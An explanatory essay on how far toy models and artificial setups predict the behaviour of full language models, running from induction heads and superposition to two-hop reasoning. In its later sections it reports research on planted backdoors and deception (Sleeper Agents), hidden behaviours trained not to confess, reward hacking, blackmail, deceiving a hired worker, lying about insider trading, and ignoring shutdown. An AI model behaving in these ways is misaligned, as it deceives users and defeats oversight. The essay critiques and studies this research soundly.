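In the smallest model tested, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects, but function-vector heads became relatively more important as model size increased. A researcher who studied only very small networks could therefore have measured those networks correctly and still drawn the wrong conclusion about large ones.

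Yin and Steinhardt think their results conflict with earlier work mainly because the two groups measured different things. The Anthropic researchers had measured how much better a network predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This shows whether the network benefits from having read more, which isn't the same as learning a new task from ten examples. An article that keeps mentioning Quillon Street becomes easier to predict as it goes on, even for a network that could never learn to give opposites. When Yin and Steinhardt used the older measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as the models grew. So the 2022 finding partly holds in larger models for predicting long texts, but not for learning tasks from examples, which is what most people now mean by in-context learning.

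Induction heads might still be necessary for that too, in a way that ablating a finished model can't reveal. Seven of the 12 models came with saved copies from different stages of training. In these, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads only after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the network learn the more complex one. If so, a model might need induction heads during training even if removing them afterwards does no harm.

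Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) studies a related question. It trains models of up to a billion parameters on four curricula, then compares the effect of removing induction heads with that of removing random heads. Even the largest models in these comparisons are small by current standards, so the balance between the two kinds of head could shift again in larger ones.

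### How can a network store more features than it has dimensions?

Researchers who study the inside of a network want to know which features it represents. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Hebrew". The network keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each number in the list is one dimension. There are many more useful features than dimensions, so they can't each have their own. Storing more features than a network has dimensions is called superposition.

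The toy model that made this idea popular comes from the 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition*, by researchers at Anthropic. Its network has to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list h and then reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close to x as possible. In the basic version, the features are sparse, meaning each is zero most of the time, and independent, so knowing that one is active doesn't help predict the others.

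The smallest example has two features and only one number to store them in. The network can store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, h is 1. The network then outputs 1 for the first feature and ReLU(−1) = 0 for the second, which is correct. This also works when only the second feature is active. When both are active with a value of 1, they cancel out, and the network outputs 0 for both.

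Whether sharing the number is worthwhile depends on how often the features are active. Say each is active with probability p. Sharing produces a squared error of 2 whenever both features are active, which averages 2p². Storing the first feature perfectly and always guessing the average for the second produces an average squared error of p(1 − p). Sharing is better when p is below one third. If each feature is active 2% of the time, the average error is 0.0008 with sharing and 0.0196 without it, about 25 times as much. If each is active half the time, sharing produces twice as much error as not sharing.

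With more dimensions, the network can arrange features in more complex ways, such as fitting five features into two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon. Each feature then overlaps by 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and by −0.81 with each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative overlaps, and a negative offset can remove the small positive ones.

The assumption of independence also affects which way of storing the features is best. If the two features in the smallest example always occur together, storing them with opposite signs loses both every time. If the network instead gives them the same sign, with a weight of about 0.71 each, it can reconstruct both perfectly from a single number. If the features never occur together, opposite signs work perfectly. The features can be equally sparse in all of these cases, so sparsity alone doesn't determine which arrangement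 is best.

Features in real text are unlikely to be independent. For example, a passage in Hebrew is more likely than most to mention Jerusalem, and a line of code is less likely to mention grief. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Anthropic researchers Olah, Turner and Conerly returned to the toy model and added this and other complications. They describe the note as very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting.

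Their main concern is interference, a side effect of superposition. Substituting the first equation into the second gives x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so WᵀW is a table of how strongly each feature affects the reconstruction of itself and every other feature. Ideally, each feature would affect only its own reconstruction, and the table would have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Superposition makes some of the entries off the diagonal nonzero, and Olah and colleagues call these interference weights.

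In one of their networks, 100 features share 20 dimensions, and each feature is active 2% of the time. The table of connections between features has 10,000 entries, and only the 100 on the diagonal are useful. If the network reconstructs every feature at full strength, each diagonal entry is 1, so the diagonal adds up to 100. Because the table is built from only 20 dimensions, its squared entries must then add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The diagonal accounts for 100 of this, which leaves at least 400 for the other 9,900 entries, so their typical size is at least 0.2. These entries do little harm when only about two features are active at a time, but they make the network hard to interpret, because nearly all the connections a researcher lists will be noise.

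To see whether real networks have the same problem, Olah and colleagues compared their toy model with earlier results from a one-layer language model. The earlier researchers had extracted features from this model and measured how strongly each one affected the probability of each possible next token. The weights had a similar distribution to those in the toy model. When researchers train two toy networks from different random starting points, the useful weights are clearly positive in both, and the interference weights in one are unrelated to those in the other. An earlier comparison of two real models looked much the same. This is the best evidence in the note that the toy model's results apply to real networks, but the evidence is a resemblance between graphs, and a one-layer language model is still closer to a toy than to an AI assistant.

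The simple toy model also differed from the language model in one important way. In the toy model, a researcher could separate useful weights from interference weights by ignoring small weights. That didn't work for the language model's feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits, because some of the feature's useful weights were no larger than its interference weights. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with a more complicated toy model. The simple model copied its input, but the new one had to calculate a set of combinations of 128 features while storing them in 16 dimensions. This worked only if they stopped training early, which they had also done with the simple model because it made that model look more like the real one.

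They then tried correlated features, using two sets of 100 features and never activating features from both sets at once. The network learned a pattern absent from the original toy model, in which features on average strengthened others in their own set and weakened those in the other set. Removing this pattern made the network perform worse. But the pattern was useful only because it reduced the effects of interference, so whether it counts as a real part of the network or a by-product depends on how researchers define those terms.

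One possible definition counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't make the network worse. Olah and colleagues point out that this can give a different answer for one weight than for many, because each weight may contain a lot of noise and a little useful signal. If removing k weights removes k units of noise and 0.1k² units of signal, then removing any one weight improves the network by 0.9 units, but removing 20 makes it worse by 20 units. As with the two medicines, the effect of changing several parts together isn't the sum of their separate effects.

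These questions are hard to settle in a large language model because there are far too many possible connections between features to test one by one. Anthropic's tools already extract tens of millions of features, and even 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections. But researchers can use the toy model as The Transmitter's essay recommended, to check methods that need less computation against a known answer. Olah and colleagues tested four such methods, including keeping the largest weights and keeping those with the largest average effect. The methods looked promising for finding the weights that helped the network most, but less so for finding every useful weight. The toy model doesn't have to represent a language model accurately for this purpose, but a method that works on independent features might still fail on correlated ones.

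### The case for synthetic training data

Small models can still be useful for research. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, whose series of papers *Physics of Language Models* trains fairly small language models on synthetic text, argues that controlled experiments with synthetic data can isolate effects that noise would hide in a large training run. Researchers who generate the text themselves know exactly what a model has seen, and can change one feature of the text while keeping everything else the same.

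If a change to a network's design raises its accuracy on one kind of reasoning from 60% to 70%, and questions of that kind make up 1% of a general test, the overall score rises by only 0.1 percentage points. That gain would be too small to notice if two identical training runs typically differ by half a point through chance. On a synthetic test made up only of these questions, the same change would raise the score by 10 points. Using a bigger model wouldn't solve this, and few researchers can afford to repeat a large training run enough times to average out the noise.

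This is a strong argument for using synthetic data to detect an effect, but not for using it to predict how the effect will behave in a model trained on ordinary text. The regression experiments were about as well controlled as experiments on neural networks can be, and their results were correct for the networks tested. But the control came from removing ordinary text, which is probably why the results didn't carry over to LLaMA. Synthetic data may also miss an effect that depends on a mix of natural and artificial material, which is a concern for tests of two-step reasoning with invented facts.

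Researchers can keep some of the control a toy model gives them while studying the full system. Yin and Steinhardt used random tokens to identify induction heads in models trained on ordinary text, then measured what those heads did on ordinary language tasks. This is close to Rust and Movshon's advice to start with artificial stimuli and test on natural ones.

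## Can adding parts back make the explanation simpler?

The LessWrong commenter also made the more surprising claim that restoring a toy model's missing parts can make a complicated theory unnecessary. Three sets of experiments come close to testing this by restoring part of a simplified setup that had produced a puzzling result.

Adding a part back to a toy model can make a puzzling result disappear without explaining it. Suppose a plant wilts in a laboratory pot but thrives in a garden. The garden soil may contain a mineral the plant needs, or the plant may be getting more water there. If the potted plant recovers when a botanist gives it more water in the same soil, the soil wasn't the explanation.

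### Learning a language by starting small

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman (1993) tested whether a neural network could learn grammar just by predicting the next word. The network read one word at a time, and with each new word it received a copy of its own previous internal state, which served as its memory. Elman used an artificial language of about two dozen words. Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number, some verbs needed an object while others couldn't take one, and nouns could have relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls".

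The network failed when it trained on the full language from the start. It sometimes matched a verb to a subject many words earlier but got a closer pair wrong, as in "the boys who the girl chase see the dog".

Elman then introduced the language in stages. The network first went through 10,000 simple sentences five times. Over the next four stages, the share of complex sentences rose from a quarter to a half, then three quarters, then all of them. This time the network learned the language. Its predictions scored 0.852, where 1 is a perfect match with the estimated probabilities of each next word.

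Elman pointed out that children hear complex sentences from the beginning, so he also tried changing the network instead of its input. He gave it the full language but wiped its memory after every third or fourth word, then after every fourth or fifth, and so on until the last stage, when he didn't wipe it at all. The first stage took 12 passes through the sentences instead of five, but the final results were as good as before.

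He suggested that a child's limited memory may be a prerequisite for learning something as complex as language. A network trained on simple sentences learns the types of word, the difference between singular and plural, and which verbs take objects, without also having to handle clauses inside clauses. Once it has learned these basics, there are fewer wrong solutions it could settle on.

This theory needed a second part because starting small sometimes ruins learning. One of Elman's examples is the exclusive-or rule, which outputs yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. If a network doesn't see the case where both are on until late in training, it learns the rule "at least one is on", which fits the other three cases, and it typically can't recover. This reverses the commenter's pattern, because the incomplete data fit a simpler rule than the full data do.

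Elman's language also left out most of what words mean. In English, meaning limits which words go together. For example, people walk dogs, but dogs don't walk people. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, built similar languages with rules of this kind, such as that only dogs could bark and only people could feed animals. A relative clause could then give information about its noun, since anything "who barks" had to be a dog. In five of the languages, the rules about meaning always held within the main clause, and held between a noun and its relative clause in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases, depending on the language. A sixth language had number agreement but no rules about meaning, much like Elman's.

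For each language, Rohde and Plaut trained 20 networks in stages and another 20 from the start on a set in which 75% of the sentences were complex. They trained every network for 26 passes through sets of 10,000 sentences and compared the best 16 in each group.

Starting with simple sentences didn't help in any of the six languages. Networks that began with complex ones did better overall, and their advantage was larger when all the relative clauses followed the rules about meaning than when none did. Later, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999) reported that limited memory was also unnecessary, and that both restrictions hindered learning as the languages became more like English.

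This example fits the commenter's pattern imperfectly. The toy language lacked meaning, and its failure inspired a theory about childhood memory, but the theory proved unnecessary even without restoring meaning. Starting small was a particular hindrance in the sixth language, which had no rules about meaning. Meaning also didn't make the languages easier to learn. The networks' final error was 0.024 on the language without it and 0.092 on the most English-like one, compared with 2.6 before training. Rohde and Plaut thought the network might have had too few neurons for all the extra rules.

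The two studies also trained their networks differently, as Rohde and Plaut describe:

| Setting | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each adjustment (learning rate) | 0.1, later 0.06 | 0.004, later 0.0003 |
| Momentum, the share of the last adjustment carried into the next | none | 0.9 |
| Random starting parameters | between −0.001 and 0.001 | between −1 and 1 |
| Outputs forced to add up to 1, like probabilities | no | yes |
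| Measure of error | squared error | divergence, which depends on the probability given to the word that came next |

When Rohde and Plaut used settings like Elman's on a language as close to his as they could make it, networks that began with complex sentences had a squared error of 0.088, about 21 times the 0.0042 they had reached with their own settings. The tiny starting parameters may partly explain the larger error. A signal that passes through two connections of strength 0.001 shrinks to a millionth of its size, so at first the network's predictions barely depend on its input.

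Poor settings could therefore explain why Elman's network failed on the full language, but not why it succeeded when trained in stages. In Rohde and Plaut's version, the staged networks did even worse, with an error of 0.107. Elman also reported getting both the failure and the success repeatedly, with various settings and network designs, so the disagreement about his original result is still partly unexplained.

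Comparing the final scores doesn't settle the question either. Rohde and Plaut tested their networks against estimated word probabilities like the ones Elman had used. Their networks did better than his on one measure (0.929 compared with 0.852) and worse on another. But the estimates were poor. Rohde and Plaut had specified the probability of every construction in their grammar, so they could calculate the correct predictions exactly. On the same scale, their networks scored 0.992 against the correct predictions, while the estimates scored only 0.934.

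They did find one condition in which starting small helped, which gives the commenter some support. They made every sentence complex and removed all the links between a noun and its relative clause, including number agreement. Networks trained in stages then had an error of 0.064, against 0.105 for the others. In a comparable language that kept number agreement, the errors were 0.081 and 0.078, so the advantage disappeared.

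Rohde and Plaut argue that these networks learn short-range patterns first without anyone arranging it, then build on them to learn longer ones. This works if the words between two related words carry some information about the first, and number agreement supplies a little. So restoring a part removed the need for special training here. But Elman's language already had number agreement, so agreement can't be what was missing from his experiment.

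### Transformers and long sequences

Long Range Arena is a standard set of tests of whether a network can connect pieces of information far apart in a long input. In one task, the network follows nested lists of instructions, such as finding the largest of several numbers when one of them is the median of another list. Others present film reviews one character at a time, or lay out a picture as a single line of up to 16,384 pixels and test whether the network can trace a path through it.

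Researchers usually trained each network on these tasks from random parameters, using only the labelled examples. This took little compute, and it seemed fair because no network had seen any extra data. Standard transformers averaged about 54% and did no better than chance on the longest pictures. In response, researchers invented specialised designs, including one called S4, which averaged 86%.

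S4 keeps a running memory that it updates with each new piece of input. If the memory were a single number x, the update would be

xₙ = a·xₙ₋₁ + uₙ

where uₙ is the new input and a controls how quickly the memory fades. After k steps, an input's influence has been multiplied by aᵏ. If a is 0.9, about 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps, but if a is 0.999, 37% remains after 1,000. The real S4 keeps many such numbers, and its designers used a mathematical theory to choose a special form for the update and starting values that make the memory fade slowly.

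In practice, though, people rarely train transformers from scratch. They pretrain them first, usually by having them predict missing or upcoming pieces of a large body of data. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, added a stage like this to the benchmark without using any outside data. Their networks first learned to fill in hidden pieces of each task's own training inputs, and only then learned to give the answers. The researchers hid half the pixels in a picture, 15% of the characters in a text and 10% of the symbols in a list. The average scores were:

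| Network | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on the task's own inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | 53.7% | 81.3% |
| Larger transformer | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

Pretraining reduced the gap between the larger transformer and S4 from 11.8 percentage points to 0.5. The choice of network therefore interacts with pretraining, because S4's advantage depends on whether the two networks are pretrained. The improvements to the transformer also interact. Enlarging it and using a newer method of marking each token's position added about 21 points, and pretraining the original transformer added about 28. Combining all these changes added about 33 points, less than the sum of the separate gains, which is about 48.

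Pretraining is also additional training, so the gains might have come only from training longer. To check, Amos and colleagues trained the networks that had no pretraining until their scores stopped improving, and also compared networks that had used equal amounts of computation. Pretraining still gave significant gains. It also helped on the list task, where the original transformer went from 36% to 60%. That improvement can't have come from learning much about the missing numbers, because the numbers in those lists are random and a network can rarely work out a hidden one from the rest.

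Pretraining on ordinary text, which is closer to how developers build language models, seems to have helped less. Amos and colleagues also tested Pythia, a 70-million-parameter transformer already trained on a large collection of text. It averaged 68.0%, only 5.3 points more than the same network with random parameters. The comparison is loose because Pythia differs from the other transformers in the study, but it suggests that the networks needed practice with the kind of input in the task more than they needed generally realistic training.

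The explanation of good performance became simpler too. Amos and colleagues tried a simpler relative of S4 in which each number in the memory updates independently of the others, and after pretraining it matched S4. On some kinds of data, a memory that faded quickly worked better than the slow-fading one S4's designers had built in. They concluded that networks could learn most of what they needed from the data, although researchers had treated the transformers' low scores as a main reason to develop new designs.

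This fits the commenter's description better than the language experiments do. Leaving out pretraining had made a complicated design look necessary, and restoring it made most of the complications redundant. S4 is still useful because designs like it can handle very long inputs with much less computation than a standard transformer. On pictures of 65,536 pixels, which the averages above leave out, pretraining raised S4's score from 67.8% to 87.1%, but Amos and colleagues have no transformer result to compare it with.

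Pretraining doesn't always make the explanation simpler. When researchers tested the gradient-descent theory of in-context learning on a pretrained model, the results left the theory an open question.

### Combining two facts

To name the city where Russ's spouse was born, you have to work out who the spouse is and then recall where they were born. Language models are much better at such questions when they can write out the first step. Whether they can also answer without writing it out matters to people who hope to supervise AI by reading its written reasoning. If a model couldn't combine even two facts without writing, it would probably have to write down the steps of any complicated plan, including a harmful one.

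Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts because a model may have already read the answer to a question about real people. They trained language models further on pairs of statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always placing the two statements in separate documents. For 450 of these pairs, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, so the models could learn to combine facts. They then tested the models on another 243 pairs, for which the training data had included only the individual facts.

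All four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the individual facts well and could generally combine them by writing out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Balesni and colleagues first looked for an explanation inside this artificial setup. A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, so it can use the first fact to look up the second only if the first is stored in an earlier layer. If facts were spread randomly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, so the wrong order couldn't fully explain a complete failure. They forced the right order anyway, by training Llama's earlier layers on the first facts and its later layers on the second, but the model still failed. They also tried training Llama to represent the spouse's name partway through its calculation. It learned to do this for the training questions but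 not for new ones.

They got a different result when they made one of the two facts real. In 17 new sets of facts, they linked invented people to real things, teaching Llama, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, so Llama had to use what it had already learned about Scala. It answered about 20% of these two-step questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. It could recall over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it succeeded on very roughly three in ten of the questions for which it could recall both facts.

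Llama could not have memorised these answers, because nobody had written about Nadia's taste in programming languages. It also did better than chance with two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The first experiment correctly measured what the models did with invented facts they had learned separately, but language models can silently combine facts in other cases.

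Restoring a natural fact changed the answer, but it didn't explain the earlier failure. Balesni and colleagues point out that even if further training stores invented facts differently from the way pretraining stores real ones, that doesn't explain why a model can combine one of each. They also found that differences in learning rate, number of passes and use of paraphrases didn't explain the result. They speculate that the model stores "Hay" in one form when it is the answer to a question and needs it in another form to look up the next fact. A model that has read about Scala in thousands of contexts may already have learned both forms, but these experiments don't test that.

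Two-step reasoning is therefore a counterexample to the commenter's pattern. After the first experiment, a researcher could have summarised the results in one sentence by saying that language models can't combine facts silently. The more accurate account is longer, because models can sometimes do so if one fact is natural or if they have seen both facts together, and nobody in the study could explain why these conditions matter.

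More natural tests add further complications. Balesni and colleagues cite Lindsey and others (2025), who traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. The model had a two-step mechanism, but also shortcuts that skipped the middle step. A theory of how it answers such questions has to include both.

Experiments with even smaller toy models had suggested that silent reasoning was possible. Balesni and colleagues describe how earlier researchers trained small transformers for 50 passes on artificial examples only three tokens long. These networks learned to combine facts, but not in examples unlike their training data. So one artificial setup indicated that transformers can learn the skill, a more realistic one indicated that they can't, and adding further realism partly restored the first result.

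Balesni and colleagues warn about two opposite errors. Researchers may conclude that a model lacks an ability it has in more normal conditions because an artificial setup hides it, or they may mistake a memorised answer or a shortcut for reasoning. Protecting against one error can increase the risk of the other. For example, invented facts prevent memorisation, but they also take the model further from the way it usually learns. The mixed test works well because one invented fact is enough to rule out a memorised answer, and the other fact can stay natural.

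### How common is the pattern?

Of the three cases, only the long-sequence experiments are a clear success. The three together can't show how often adding parts makes a theory simpler. They are well known because the restored part, or something that changed along with it, made a difference. A researcher who restores a part and gets the same result has a less interesting paper to write. Even if the cases were a random sample, one success in three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

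One good example is still enough to support the commenter's modest claim. Applying the idea to a particular toy model is harder, because making a setup more realistic usually changes several things at once. If Rohde and Plaut had trained networks only on languages with meaning, they might have concluded that meaning made Elman's stages unnecessary. They could rule this out because they had also used their new settings on a language without meaning.

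## Do artificial safety tests predict how complete AI systems behave?

AI safety researchers often want to study a flaw that ordinary models show rarely or not at all. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, a tester would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a single case isn't enough to test whether a remedy works. So researchers give a model the flaw on purpose and call the result a model organism, a term from biology. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares these models to mice with induced diseases, which medical researchers use to study treatments before testing them on people.

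A model organism is an unusual toy model because the network can be full-sized. Researchers instead simplify the origin of its flaw. The flaw usually comes from thousands of examples that researchers selected to produce it, whereas a flaw in an ordinary model would develop during training on an enormous variety of text and tasks.

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave deceptively when a trigger appeared. They compared the models' behaviour with and without the trigger to check that the models hadn't learned to misbehave all the time. The researchers then tried to remove the deception with safety training, but it persisted, as *Artificial Organisations* (2026) recounts. Wang, Bau and Wallace report in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (2026) that the models' scores on general tests shifted by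 only 1% to 6%, some up and some down.

This is good evidence against assuming that safety training will remove any hidden flaw. It is weaker evidence about flaws that arise unintentionally, because those might be easier or harder to remove than planted ones.

### The traces that training leaves

Researchers can use model organisms, as they use very small networks, to check a method against a known answer. They plant a flaw in a model and see whether the method reveals it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such tests may be much too easy.

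The researchers examined 33 model organisms, made by fine-tuning seven language models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Twenty of the organisms had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about how to bake a cake. Six had trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, six kept a secret word in a guessing game, and one favoured cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

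Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of unrelated text through each organism and through the model it came from. At each of the first five tokens, they recorded the activations (the numbers a network calculates as it reads) in the middle layer, then worked out the average difference:

δ = average of (h_organism − h_original)

Here h is the list of activations at that token. The passages have nothing in common, so δ mostly captures the changes from fine-tuning that appear regardless of the text. The researchers converted δ into the words it most resembled. For the organism that favoured cats, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The researchers also added a magnified δ to the organism's activations while it responded to ordinary requests. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

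They gave these results to a language model acting as an investigator, which could also send five prompts to the organism and the original. It identified the general subject or purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An investigator without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. This standard was lenient, since recognising that an organism had trained on cake baking was enough. When the investigator also had to get most of the details right, it succeeded for 30% of the organisms with the results and 1% without them.

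Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every document in the training data is about cakes, a network can reduce its error by always favouring cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activations along δ with the same part of the original model's. For example, if δ points along the first of two numbers, and the activations are (5, 3) in the organism and (1, 2) in the original, the result is (1, 3). This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents but made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the bias towards one subject helped only during fine-tuning. The result for the third model was unclear, because replacing its activations along any direction tended to make its predictions worse.

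Training on ordinary chat, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces. A method that succeeds on narrowly trained model organisms may therefore be detecting how narrow the training was, and could do much worse on a flaw that developed during broad training.

Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data reduced the traces significantly, even when the researchers mixed only 4,000 ordinary documents with the 40,000 about each set of false facts. But the mixture also made one of the three models less likely to learn the false facts. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

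### More lifelike organisms

Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on that advice. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Without this adjustment, a method might have produced easier model organisms just by making the quirk stronger.

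Szablewski and colleagues designed one of their methods for giving models quirks to resemble real training. Because the training data for OLMo 2, an open language model, is public, they could repeat a late stage of its training with a quirk worked into some of the original data. Investigators often found these quirks among the hardest to identify. Quirks that a model had learned from another quirky model's answers were also hard to identify. One detection method uses a language model trained to describe another network's activations in words. Its average accuracy was 41.1% on models trained directly to have a quirk and 16.3% on those that had learned one from another model.

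Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect on this method. It made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, substantially easier in two, and left the difficulty about the same in four. Minder and colleagues read activations in other ways, so this result doesn't directly contradict theirs. With a method that both teams used, adding unrelated data did tend to make the quirks harder to find. But researchers can't assume that it will make a test harder.

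The training method that produced the most readable model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a quirk) for one quirk often didn't for another, and changing the underlying network sometimes changed the ranking of training methods again. A detection method's score on one organism is therefore a poor guide to its score on another. However, the models had only about a billion parameters, and the quirks included harmless ones that don't need to be detected in practice, such as a fondness for Italian food.

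*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with more worrying behaviours in a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers made 56 organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Half learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. They then trained all of the organisms not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

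An investigator that could only chat with the organisms identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Most of the improvement came from organisms trained on documents, where the success rate was over 80%. The improvement was modest for organisms trained on conversations, and mostly vanished if they had also received the stronger training against confessing. Similarly, among organisms with the weaker training against confessing, tools for reading or changing activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents, but left it at about 34% for those trained on conversations.

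Sheshadri and colleagues also had trouble combining their tools with the investigator. Running a full investigation for every version of a tool would have taken too long, so during development they instead checked whether the tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Some tools passed this check but didn't help the investigator, which might hardly use them or might fail to separate the evidence from the noise.

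An organism can also be unrealistic in ways that have nothing to do with its flaw. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (Tan, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that existing organisms followed instructions much less reliably than the models they were made from, and had less consistent preferences. Some still did well on standard tests of knowledge, so their makers could easily have missed the damage from training.

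Wang and colleagues propose measuring this kind of damage. One of their tests gives a judge, which is another language model, a piece of reasoning and asks whether it came from the organism or the original. If the judge is right with probability d, the organism scores

naturalness = 2 × (1 − d)

An organism gets a perfect score of 1 when the judge can only guess, and so is right half the time. The 80 published organisms that answered yes-or-no questions using a hidden rule averaged 0.467, meaning the judge was right about 77% of the time. Scores improved when Wang and colleagues retrained the organisms on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of having them copy examples.

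Wang and colleagues also built organisms with medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Adding general chat data to the training made the organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the organisms picked up the style of that data. With one set of chat data, 11.1% of their reasoning was in bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The organisms already had almost no readable traces, so the added data had little to remove. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to do so.

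They recommend moving the organism partway back towards the original model:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_organism

If a weight was 2 in the original and 3 in the organism, setting q to 0.8 gives 2.8. In one organism with a bias about patients' age, the bias was about as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and it fell below the researchers' threshold only when q was 0.6 or lower. As q decreased, the organism's medical accuracy and style of reasoning moved back towards the original's.

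Making organisms more like normal models doesn't always make their flaws harder to find. Organisms with the racial bias had more bias-related words in their activations when they kept more of their medical accuracy, but those with a gender bias had fewer when they kept more of their general chat ability. Wang and colleagues note that these are only correlations, and that researchers could improve scores on their measures of realism without making the organisms more realistic.

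Researchers can also let a flaw develop instead of planting it. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring, without doing the task as intended. In late 2025, Anthropic studied misalignment that arose from reward hacking in realistic training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes recent evidence that reward hacking generalises widely, so a model that learns to cheat on some tasks may behave badly on others. Such a flaw should be closer to what developers might produce by accident, though researchers still choose the tasks and the scoring.

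### What a planted flaw can still show

People who defend model organisms can accept most of these criticisms. One organism is enough to prove that a flaw is possible, however artificial its training was. But because researchers deliberately train the flaw into model organisms, creating more of them can't show how common it is in ordinary models.

Organisms can also help researchers compare remedies, which requires less realism than predicting how well each remedy will work. Suppose remedy A removes a planted flaw from 60% of organisms and remedy B removes it from 30%. If natural flaws are half as easy to remove, the figures become 30% and 15%, and A is still the better choice. The comparison misleads only if the ranking changes, which could happen if A exploits something peculiar to planted flaws, as some detection methods seem to do. In AuditBench, tools that helped with one kind of organism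 didn't help with another, which suggests that this is a real concern. Szablewski and colleagues sensibly recommend testing each detection method on organisms made in many different ways.

### Talking apes and scheming machines

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and simplify its surroundings, for example by placing it in a fictional company where misbehaving would help it reach its goal. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations like this on at least 14 models from six companies. It says the results come from researchers actively looking for serious misbehaviour under controlled conditions.

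In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticise earlier research of this kind on scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Examples like this thrilled researchers, but they rarely counted how often an ape produced nonsense or asked how often a good combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed them systematically. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and that Nim produced long strings of signs with no grammar, mostly asking for an orange. Funding for the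 field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues also think that scheming research relies too heavily on striking anecdotes. According to one popular story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the site and did the browsing for the model. In a separate study, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. The result shows that a model can produce blackmail, but it provides very little evidence about how often one would do so in ordinary use.

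Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies lack a proper comparison. If researchers tell a model to finish its work at all costs and then tell it to shut down, it will sometimes keep working. It could be trying to avoid shutdown, or it could be responding inconsistently to conflicting instructions. They suggest a harmless version, in which a model has to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If it wavers between desserts about as often as it wavers about shutting down, researchers have less reason to think it is trying to survive.

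The dessert test would help explain the behaviour, but it wouldn't show that the behaviour is safe, because a model that ignores a shutdown command out of confusion has still ignored it. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they don't claim that it is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They also acknowledge that some researchers are careful about their claims. One team whose model lied about insider trading in a simulation called its single example an existence proof and said that it couldn't show how likely such behaviour was. However, other people may later cite the result as though it could.

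### What automatic tests leave out

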